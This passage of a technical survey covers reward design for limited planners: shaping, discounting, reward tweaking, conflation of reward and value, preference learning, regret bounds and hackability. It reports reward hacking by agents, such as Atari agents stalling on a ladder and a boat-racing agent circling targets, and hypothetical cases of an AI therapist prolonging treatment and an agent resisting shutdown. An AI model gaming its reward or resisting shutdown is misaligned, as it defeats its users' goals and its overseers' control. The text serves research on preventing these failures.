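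The best reward can even reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's experiments, the agent learns by trial and error and is limited by its lifespan rather than its search depth. It can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and use them to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. The best reward in this range was high for worms and strongly negative for fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward did the opposite. With the designer's own reward, the agent needed a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before fishing became worthwhile.

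### Designed rewards compared with leaf evaluation

A potential is only one kind of designed reward. Sorg and colleagues show what other kinds can add by comparing two trajectories that share a start state and an end state but pass through different states in between. A leaf evaluation adds the same amount to both trajectories, so it can't change their order, but a reward on single steps can. Designed rewards can therefore produce every ranking of trajectories that a leaf evaluation can, and others that it can't.

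This extra freedom doesn't help if the planner's only error comes from stopping early, because using V* at the leaves corrects that error completely. But planners for large problems also have to sample, which causes errors inside the tree.

Sparse Sampling, one of the two sampling planners studied, draws a few possible next states for each action instead of considering them all. This makes its estimates noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 0.5.

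UCT, the other planner, samples whole trajectories and scores an action by the average return of those that start with it. Early in the search, the samples include bad moves after that action, which lower its score. For example, if an action leads to a square with one exit worth 1 and another worth 0, the action is worth 1 because the agent can choose the better exit, but UCT may at first score it at about 0.5.

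Sorg and colleagues compared the approaches in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and both the goal and the pits sent it back to the start. In the Sparse Sampling tests, the agent slipped sideways on a fifth of its moves. While the agent acted, a gradient method adjusted its reward to increase the task reward it earned. The method could adjust either a general reward, which had a separate number for every transition, or a potential, which had one for every cell. The researchers also tested a learned value function and the exact V* as leaf evaluations.

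When Sparse Sampling drew two next states per action, the general rewards beat the learned leaf evaluations at each depth and came close to optimal behaviour. An agent using V* did worse at depth 3 than at depth 1, because V* already contains everything a deeper search could find and the extra depth only added sampling errors.

They ran UCT with 100 sampled trajectories in mazes where moves never slipped. General rewards again came close to optimal at every depth tested. Leaf evaluations did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. At depth 5, the tuned potential also beat V*, so the true value function isn't always the best potential for a planner that samples.

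These mazes are small enough for every transition to have its own reward value, and the agent needed tens of thousands of steps to tune those values. A designer couldn't write such a reward in advance. Sorg's dissertation also reports an advantage for designed rewards in Othello, which has about 10²⁸ states, so the effect isn't limited to small problems.

### When a shorter horizon helps

So far the limited planner has had an accurate model, or at least one that improved quickly. If the model is wrong, looking further ahead can make the plan worse.

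Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 after 5 steps or 2 after 50, and its model omits a 2% risk per step that the task ends early. Without discounting, the agent chooses the larger reward, whose expected value is 2 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.73, over the nearer one, whose expected value is 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. With a discount factor below about 0.985, the agent chooses the nearer reward and does better on average, even though the designer doesn't value early rewards more.

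Jiang and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2015, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari added further bounds in 2016. Lefebvre and Durand build on both in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025). In this work, shallow planning means planning with a low discount factor γ, not a search that stops at a fixed depth. They split the loss into bias, which is what the agent would lose by using the lower discount factor in a perfect model, and variance, which is the further loss from planning in an inaccurate model. Lowering γ tends to increase the bias and can reduce the variance.

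The 2016 bound on the bias is

(δ/2) · κ · (γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B)(1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))].

Here γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor and κ is the largest difference in value between two states. δ, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If δ is 0, actions affect only the immediate reward, so an agent with γ = 0 loses nothing.

With γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the bound is 9 when actions fully determine the next state. It is still 4.5 when an action can shift only 1% of the probability, because the agent has about a hundred steps to use that influence.

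Lefebvre and Durand tighten the bound by considering only the states where the short-sighted policy acts differently. They also bound the variance, and this second bound falls to zero as the model improves. Calculating these bounds requires the true model, so they are useful for judging which tasks suit a short horizon but don't give a formula for γ.

The agent also may not see the whole state. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random decision processes with ten states and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent saw less, and an agent that couldn't tell any states apart needed no foresight.

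They then trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest discount factor (0.98) worked best. With moderate noise, some lower factors did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The agents learned policies instead of searching in a model, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the bounds.

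### Replacing distant rewards with a guess

A low discount simply ignores distant rewards. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with a guess. Their method needs a heuristic h(s), which is an estimate of V*, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The agent then solves a changed task with this reward and discount:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ.

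At λ = 1 this is the original task, and at λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything later. If h equals V*, the agent still plans optimally with the shorter horizon, whatever the value of λ. The reward then includes (1 − λ)γV*(s′), and the discounted value of the next state is λγV*(s′). These add up to γV*(s′), as in the original Bellman equation.

In the earlier tree, λ = 0.5 lowers the discount from 0.9 to 0.45. Without a heuristic, the agent goes left even if it searches all three steps, since left is worth 2.45 and right only 0.45² × 10 = 2.03. With h = V*, left is again worth 3.62 and right 8.1. Even a heuristic that gives every state half its true value makes the agent go right, with 3.01 for left and 5.06 for right.

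Cheng and colleagues show that their changed task is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the original γ, solved by an agent that plans with the lower discount λγ. In the previous section, a much smaller mismatch between the shaping and planning discounts made an agent wait forever, but its potential was ten times the true value. The mismatch is harmless when the potential, here the heuristic h, is accurate, but its effect grows with the error in h. If h is within ε of V*, apart from a constant, the loss from using it is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this worst-case loss is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 2,550ε at λ = 0.5, which is a good reason to keep λ high when the heuristic is doubtful.

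Underestimating a state's value is also safer than overestimating it. An overvalued state can attract the agent wherever it goes, while undervaluing states matters mainly along the best route. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics. Classic search algorithms use the opposite, heuristics that never underestimate the achievable return.

Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on simulated robots, with 30 runs per method, and raised λ towards 1 during training so that the heuristic gradually lost its influence. In a reaching task with a reward of −1 until the arm arrived, a heuristic based on distance made learning much faster, while the standard algorithm struggled with or without ordinary shaping. In four other tasks, the heuristic came from the records of earlier agents. Learning was again faster overall, though the gain was small in one task and the agents may have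 settled on a worse solution in another. Lowering the discount without a heuristic didn't help. They tuned the schedule for λ for each task after tuning the other settings for the standard algorithm, so part of the advantage may come from the extra tuning.

### Learning a reward that makes up for the discount

The other remedy is to keep the low discount factor and change the reward until the agent's choices suit the undiscounted task. For tasks with a known number of steps, Tessler and Mannor (2020) prove in *Reward Tweaking* that for every γ above 0, there is a surrogate reward whose discounted return ranks all trajectories by their undiscounted task return.

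Dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discount. In one example, going left gives 0.5 twice, and going right gives 0 and then 2. At γ = 0.2, left is worth 0.6 and right 0.4, so the agent goes left. Dividing the second rewards by 0.2 turns them into 2.5 and 10. The agent then values left at 1 and right at 2, the undiscounted totals, so it goes right.

This construction shows why the surrogate generally has to depend on time. It fails at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts and no surrogate can rank whole trajectories. Even then, some reward still gives the right best policy, as the one-step planner with Φ = V* shows. The construction also doesn't help a planner that stops at a fixed depth, because the planner doesn't count rewards beyond that depth, however large they are.

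Tessler and Mannor instead learn the surrogate from experience. Their program compares pieces of past trajectories and adjusts the surrogate until the piece with the higher task return also has the higher discounted surrogate return. In a small grid, each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle, where it gives −0.5. Below a γ of about 0.7, an ordinary agent stays in the puddle and scores −11, while the best policy leads to the goal and scores −6.5. At low values of γ, an agent looking only one step ahead could follow the learned surrogate towards the goal.

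In another test, on a simulated hopping robot, the standard algorithm did best at γ = 0.99. Reward tweaking raised average performance at that value from about 3,200 to 3,400 and also helped at lower values of γ. The 6% gain is weak evidence because there were only five runs per setting. Results varied more between runs as γ fell, since a good surrogate reward is harder to learn for a shorter horizon. The method did not reduce the instability above γ = 0.99, and it needs considerably more computing time.

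### Testing the reward again when the planner improves

A reward that makes up for a planner's limits may become harmful when somebody removes those limits. Suppose the designer of the earlier tree has no potential and adds a bonus of 4 for turning right at the start. The depth-2 planner now goes right, sees the 10 from there and collects it. Suppose also that a two-step path leads from the right-hand square back to the start. These are the planner's options at the right-hand square:

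| Search depth | Go on to the 10 | Go back for the bonus | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.00 | 0 | Go on |
| 4 | 9.00 | 3.97 | Go on |
| 5 | 9.00 | 9.80 | Go back |

At depth 5, the planner looks far enough ahead to plan on collecting the bonus again and then the 10. It goes back for the bonus, faces the same choice when it returns, and goes back again. The deeper planner never collects the 10, although the reward and the task haven't changed.

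In Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward also depended on how long the agent had to learn. The reward that was best for a lifetime of 25,000 steps kept the agent eating worms, but by step 26,000, an agent whose reward was tuned for a 26,000-step lifetime had overtaken it. Sorg chose a new reward for each search depth in the worm-hunting experiment, so that experiment doesn't show how a reward tuned for one depth performs at another.

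Potentials are less risky in this respect. If the planner has an accurate model and doesn't sample, a bounded error in Φ matters less as the search gets deeper, because a planner searching to depth d multiplies the error by γ^d. An error in an ordinary bonus doesn't fade like this. But the maze results show that a planner that samples can get worse with depth even when its potential is exact.

A designer should therefore test a tuned reward again after any change to the search depth, the number of samples, the discount or the model. The test should run the changed planner once with the tuned reward and once with the task reward alone, and compare the task returns. If the task reward alone now does as well, the designer can drop the tuning.

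## When shaping turns a means into an end

With the optimal value function V* as the potential, shaping lets even a planner that looks one step ahead choose well. But if the agent receives V* itself as its reward, it may stay in a promising position and never earn the rewards that make the position promising. V* already counts the rewards that the agent can collect later, so the agent is credited with them in advance, and again on every step that it stays there. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it rewards only changes in potential.

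*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this mistake conflating reward and value. The agent treats something people want only as a means (an instrumental goal) as something they want for its own sake (a terminal goal). The paper shows that a small amount of conflation can produce the worst possible behaviour.

### A means, an end and a long wait

Their example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε per step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, where the reward is a large number M. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state.

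Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step. Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. On the intended cycle, the agent spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one step at each goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1.

Suppose a designer tries to encourage progress by raising the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 1. Under this proxy reward, the intended cycle earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its average task reward is −1 per step.

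The terminal goal still has 20 times the reward of the instrumental goal, which looks like a safe margin. But the agent can spend at most about 1% of its time at the terminal goal, so the 20 adds only 0.196 to the average. It can spend all its time at the instrumental goal. In the extended version, which contains the proofs, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a condition for the agent to stay. The proxy reward at the instrumental goal has to be higher than in the common state and also higher than

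[r̂(common) + ε·r̂(terminal)] / (1 + ε),

where r̂ is the proxy reward. With these numbers, anything above 0.198 is enough.

The same example shows the difference between rewarding value and rewarding changes in value. When policies are scored by average reward, the value of a state is the total by which future rewards exceed the average. If the common state has value 0, the instrumental goal has value 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8.

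| Reward the agent gets | Average if it stays at the instrumental goal | Average over the intended cycle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | −1 | 0.19 | Cycle |
| Task reward, but 1 at the instrumental goal | 1 | 0.21 | Stay |
| V* | 18.6 | 0.38 | Stay |
| Task reward plus changes in V* | −1 | 0.19 | Cycle |

In the last row, the agent gains 18.6 when it reaches the instrumental goal and 1.2 when it moves on, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state. The shaping adds up to zero over the cycle.

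### How much conflation is enough

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, after multiplying it by a positive constant and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is equivalent to the value function. The proxy with a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal has a degree of about 0.10.

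Their Theorem 1 concerns this three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree of conflation has an average task reward of −1.

A rough calculation shows why. The value of the instrumental goal is close to M − 1, so a proxy with degree β gives it a reward of about βM − 1. The intended cycle averages about εM. Staying therefore wins once β is above roughly ε + 1/M, which shrinks towards zero as M grows and ε falls. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.06. (The proof uses stricter conditions. For a degree of 0.1, it asks for M above 900, although 20 is enough here.)

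### Looking further ahead with the same proxy

Marklund and colleagues use average reward throughout, which amounts to an unlimited horizon. Repeating the calculation with a discount shows that the same proxy does no harm when the agent is short-sighted enough.

At the instrumental goal, staying forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) by the proxy. Let W be the value of moving on at every visit. The agent gets 1 now and 20 on the next step, then has to wait in the common state before it can return:

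W = 1 + 20γ + γ³εW / [1 − γ(1 − ε)].

The last term is the value of the next visit, discounted for the wait. Solving for W with ε = 0.01 gives these results:

| γ | Stay | Move on | Choice | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10.0 | 20.4 | Move on | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 23.4 | Move on | 0.19 |
| 0.96 | 25.0 | 24.6 | Stay | −1 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 40.6 | Stay | −1 |

The agent's choice changes at a γ of about 0.959. An agent that behaves as intended in tests at 0.95 will therefore follow the worst possible policy if someone later raises γ to 0.96, even with the same reward.

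Limiting the search depth gives much less protection than discounting. Without a discount, a planner that looks one step ahead compares 1 for staying with 20 for moving on, so it moves on. A planner that looks two steps ahead compares 1 + 20 = 21 for staying once and then moving on with 20 + 0 = 20 for moving on immediately, so it stays. It then faces the same choice at every step and never leaves, like the agent with a moving window that never collected its growing prize. With the task reward, this planner would move on immediately, because each step of waiting lowers its total by 1.

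### Why learned rewards contain value

Designers who add a bonus for progress can cause this problem by hand, but Marklund and colleagues are mainly concerned with rewards learned from human choices. Christiano and colleagues describe the standard method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A program then fits a reward to their choices, assuming that they pick the first clip with probability

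σ(total reward in the first clip − total reward in the second),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This assumes that people consider only the rewards within the clips. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, gives a simple reason to doubt it. If neither clip shows a robot reaching the treasure, the model predicts that people will be indifferent, but they would probably pick the clip in which the robot gets closer.

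*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the value of its last state. Theorem 2 in the later paper covers the case where people choose this way but the program uses the standard assumption. Suppose each clip is a single move, both clips start in the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and there is unlimited data. The learned reward is then V* plus a constant. The reward in the shared starting state cancels, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two end states. The program models choices using rewards alone, so it learns these values as rewards.

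In the three-state example, suppose a person compares a clip that stays at the instrumental goal with one that moves on. The values differ by 1.2, so 77% of the time the person picks the clip that moves on. The program correctly learns that the terminal goal is better than the instrumental goal by 1.2, and it also learns that the instrumental goal is better than the common state by 18.6. An agent with this reward stays at the instrumental goal forever, even though the person usually preferred moving on.

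Real data couldn't determine the 18.6 precisely, because the person would prefer the instrumental goal to the common state almost every time. This imprecision doesn't help much, since any estimate above about 0.012 has the same effect.

By Theorem 3, learning from single moves produces the worst policy in this example whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), or about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. Reaching the terminal goal is worthwhile only if M is above 1, so this failure occurs in nearly every version of the example in which the agent has something to gain. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in that case, but they don't prove how much value remains in the mixture.

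### Evidence from Atari games

They cite evidence from a more complex environment. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games using rewards learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In one test, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the agent's learned reward rose while its game score collapsed.

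In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, and the agent then stays on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding, without catching him. Marklund and colleagues see a conflation of means and ends in both games, though they attribute part of the Private Eye result to a different fault. The agent sometimes jumps at the suspect and misses, which suggests the reward model also rewarded near misses.

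These cases show what a reward for a means can do, but they are weak evidence that human anticipation produced that reward. Most of the labels in the study came from a program that chose the clip with the higher game score, which involves no anticipation. The frozen models seem to have been trained on the program's labels, since Ibarz and colleagues picked each one from the best of several runs and had only one run for each setup with human labels. The researchers point to imprecise timing in the model's rewards as an explanation. In some setups, they also automatically labelled clips from expert demonstrations as better than the agent's early clips, which could have led the model to reward any place along the expert's route.

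Their results with human labels fit the theory better. In Pong and Breakout, annotators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The annotators rewarded the means even though their instructions were to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. With a single run per setup, it's hard to know how common such failures are.

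Rewarding a means can also help. In Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it was positive for any behaviour that typically came before high reward. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting agent beat one trained by the same algorithm on the real score.

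### Two warning signs

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often;
- some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The first property keeps the average reward of the intended behaviour low, and the second gives the agent somewhere harmful to stay. A designer can check for both by finding the states or short loops that the agent can repeat indefinitely and comparing their average proxy reward with that of the intended behaviour. In a well-known failure of this kind, an agent in a boat-racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Rewards for partial progress in language-model training, which a later section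 covers, need the same check.

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. The first is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A reward function learned from choices between transcripts would probably give credit for these short periods of resistance. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist may earn more reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

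In the other case, people want an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown then have a high value, and rewarding the agent for taking them gives it a reason to stay on and take more. Its reason to resist shutdown is the reward for approaching it, whereas in the usual argument, an AI system might resist because staying on helps it achieve some other goal.

They acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. (The next section covers more general bounds on reward error.) They also consider their definition of conflation too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two warning signs are therefore an informed guess about where to look. The signs seem reasonable, since the time-share calculation doesn't depend on having exactly three states, but nobody has yet measured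 how well they predict failures.

### Separating reward from value

A designer who writes the bonus by hand can turn it into a potential, so staying at the instrumental goal earns nothing extra. For learned rewards, Marklund and Van Roy suggest fitting both a reward and a value function to people's choices and giving only the reward to the agent. In chess, for example, people may prefer clips where a player captures the opponent's queen. The value function can account for that preference, so the reward can stay at zero until someone wins.

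They prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward expresses the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person judges a clip by imagining how it continues, and that the clip has no permanent effect on that future. Any pair of reward and value functions that fits all the choices then includes a correct reward, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works.

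In their experiment, two simulated people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, and so valued all the corners highly. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest. That error may still be too large, because in the three-state example an error of 0.06 on that scale at the instrumental goal is enough to make the agent stay there. The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes, which real people may not.

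Showing people only pairs of clips that end in the same state makes learning faster. Both clips then have the same final-state value, which cancels out, so the choice depends only on reward. This helped most when the values were large compared with the rewards.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. The standard method then learns the advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because it amounts to potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. In the three-state example, the reward is 0 for moving on and about −1.2 for staying.

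However, errors in a learned advantage can make the moves around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, and a planner may then go round it forever. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend skipping the planning and taking the action with the highest learned advantage in each state. This prevents small errors from accumulating around a loop, but the agent still relies on the person's beliefs. If the person wrongly thinks that the left edge of a grid leads round to the treasure, they will prefer moves to the left, and the agent will go left too.

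Another precaution is to keep collecting human feedback while the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen, because otherwise annotators could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a Pong agent whose reward came only from early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. But continued feedback works only if people notice the problem in time, and Marklund and colleagues warn that the agent may settle on another instrumental goal after each correction.

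## Estimating how much reward error a planner can tolerate

Learned rewards contain errors, and hand-written ones usually do too. A designer who can't remove them all needs to know how much the remaining errors could reduce task return. If the errors are small on every step, a short formula gives an upper limit on that reduction.

### The basic bound

Suppose the proxy reward differs from the task reward by at most ε for every action in every state. For any policy, the two returns then differ by at most

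ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

The planner chooses the policy with the highest proxy return. Its regret is the task return it loses by not following the best policy for the task. To bound the regret, compare the two policies in three steps:

- the best policy's proxy return is at most ε/(1−γ) below its task return;
- the chosen policy's proxy return is at least as high as the best policy's, because the planner maximised it;
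- the chosen policy's task return is at most ε/(1−γ) below its proxy return.

The regret is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.01 and task rewards between 0 and 1, this gives:

| γ | Regret at most | Largest possible return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

A longer effective horizon raises the bound, but it raises the largest possible return by the same factor.

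The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If two actions give task rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 on every step and the proxy gives both 0.50, the planner may always take the worse one and lose 0.02 per step. If the planner's policy falls short of the highest proxy return by δ, the bound rises by δ.

The same argument applies to estimates of whole returns. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, use it for an agent that decides whether to learn from each new experience. The agent predicts the policy it would have with and without the experience, estimates both returns, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the estimate. If each estimate is within ε of the true return, accepting an experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the same estimator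 scores both policies and many of its errors cancel.

### Which errors are dangerous

Even when a bound limits the loss to 2% of the largest possible return, an agent can lose all the return available in a particular task. Suppose an agent stands at the exit of a maze, where leaving gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other reward is 0. The proxy is correct except that it gives 0.01 for each step of waiting. At γ = 0.999, waiting forever has a proxy return of 10, so the agent never leaves and its task return is 0. The loss of 1 is within the bound of 20, but the bound is useless here because no policy could lose more than 1.

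A designer should therefore compare ε with the average reward per step of the intended behaviour, not with the largest single reward. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, the intended cycle earned only 0.19 per step, so an error of 2 in one state was more than ten times as large. If the error in every state is much smaller than the intended behaviour's average reward per step, the planner keeps most of the return.

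The basic bound uses the largest error in any state, even one the agent can't reach, so errors that are large in only a few states need a different calculation. An error in one state changes a policy's return by the size of the error times the discounted number of visits to that state. Suppose the proxy reward is 10 too high in a state that the agent can first reach after 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, a single visit at step 100 adds 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 to the proxy return, while staying there forever adds about 366. The main danger is therefore a large overestimate in a state that the planner can reach, especially if it can stay there.

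Reachability depends on the planner as well as the environment. A planner that searches 50 steps ahead won't find that state from the start, but one that searches 150 will. This proxy, like a tuned reward, therefore needs retesting whenever the planner improves.

In 2022, Pan and colleagues ran an early experiment on misspecified rewards and more capable agents. They wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). In some of their plots, the proxy and task returns both rise at first, then the task return suddenly collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. Opryshko and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that reward hacking can become more common as models grow more complex. Since Pan and colleagues built the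 proxies to study misspecification, five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

Gao and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall when they optimised a language model against a learned reward, as described in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The fall was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data, so improving the reward can offset some of the extra pressure from a stronger agent. The next section covers the problem in current models, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys.

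### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The largest difference between two rewards can greatly overstate the regret from planning with one instead of the other. For example, potential-based shaping with a potential of 100 in one state and zero elsewhere changes some rewards by 100. At γ = 0.99, the basic bound then allows a regret of 20,000, but the actual regret is zero because shaping leaves the best policies unchanged.

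Canonicalised measures, such as EPIC and STARC, correct for this. They first convert each reward to a standard form shared by all rewards that differ from it only by potential-based shaping. They then remove differences of scale and compare the results.

Karwowski and colleagues use a STARC measure that expresses the difference between two reward functions as an angle. They describe each policy by the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Part of a reward function may add the same amount to every policy's return, so the measure removes that part from both reward functions and takes the angle between what remains. The angle is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies identically.

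Consider a task with one state, three actions and no end. Adding a constant to every reward is then the only form of shaping, so the standard form is the reward minus its average:

| Reward | Values for the three actions | Largest difference from the task reward | Standard form | Angle to the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 | 0° |
| Proxy A | 100, 101, 102 | 100 | −1, 0, 1 | 0° |
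| Proxy B | 0, 2, 1 | 1 | −1, 1, 0 | 60° |

Proxy A is harmless. Proxy B looks much closer to the task reward, but it makes the planner take the second action and lose 1 on every step.

The angle depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer has to recalculate it when the environment changes. The designer also needs a task reward to compare the proxy with, and this may not have been written down. In that case, the designer can write several rewards that might express the task and calculate the angle between the proxy and each one. If the angle to a plausible candidate is large, the designer has a reason to settle what the task is before running the planner.

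### When a proxy reverses the ranking of policies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a task reward hackable if any change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the task return. They make no assumption about how the agent optimises or how close to optimal it gets, since learning algorithms often stop at imperfect policies and then improve suddenly.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at some number, and the proxy assigns its own numbers:

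| Owner's values | Proxy | Hackable? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom together score above the kitchen alone |

Leaving out one room is safe in the first row, but only if the robot always or never cleans each room. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, has an expected proxy return of 0.5 and an expected value of 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and is worth 1 to the owner. The first policy has the higher proxy return even though the second is worth more to the owner.

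Their Theorem 1 generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains some policy and all small changes to its action probabilities, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because each reward has a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest, and unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because small changes are still possible.

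By this definition, almost every proxy is hackable, including one whose regret is at most 2%. The definition counts reversals of any size, even ones that an agent is very unlikely to discover. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change, which would have a low proxy return and a high true return. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and suggest counting only reversals above a minimum size. Hackability alone is therefore weak evidence that a particular planner will fail.

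An exact planner can always choose a single action in each state, which leaves finitely many policies. According to Theorem 2, for any finite set of policies and any reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on a line, and a proxy can only rank the two policies in the same order as the reward, reverse them or make them equal.

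Even where such a proxy exists, the designer has to find it. Skalse and colleagues published software for small environments that lists every ranking of policies that some reward can express and every way to simplify a ranking by turning preferences into ties. With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 strict rankings of them, and rewards can express 12 of those rankings. For the cleaning robot, a designer can compare all eight sets of rooms. In a large environment, a designer can find faults by searching for reversals but can't rule them out that way.

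Even with a correct reward, a planner can choose badly if its world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to two transition models, calling them exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first model but a lower return under the second. The earlier planner that overlooked a 2% risk per step is an example, because it preferred a distant reward that was actually worth less than the alternative. On large sets of policies, any two models that give different rankings are exploitable, unless one gives every policy the same return. The paper shows that the conditions in the corrected Theorem 2 do not guarantee a safe model even for finite sets of policies.

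The horizon length also matters. At γ = 0, errors in the transition model have no effect because only the immediate reward counts. For higher γ, the paper derives a safe horizon within which these errors cannot cause reversals larger than a chosen size.

### Leaving something out of the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study rewards that omit something people value. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent can't increase every attribute indefinitely. The proxy reward counts only some of the attributes.

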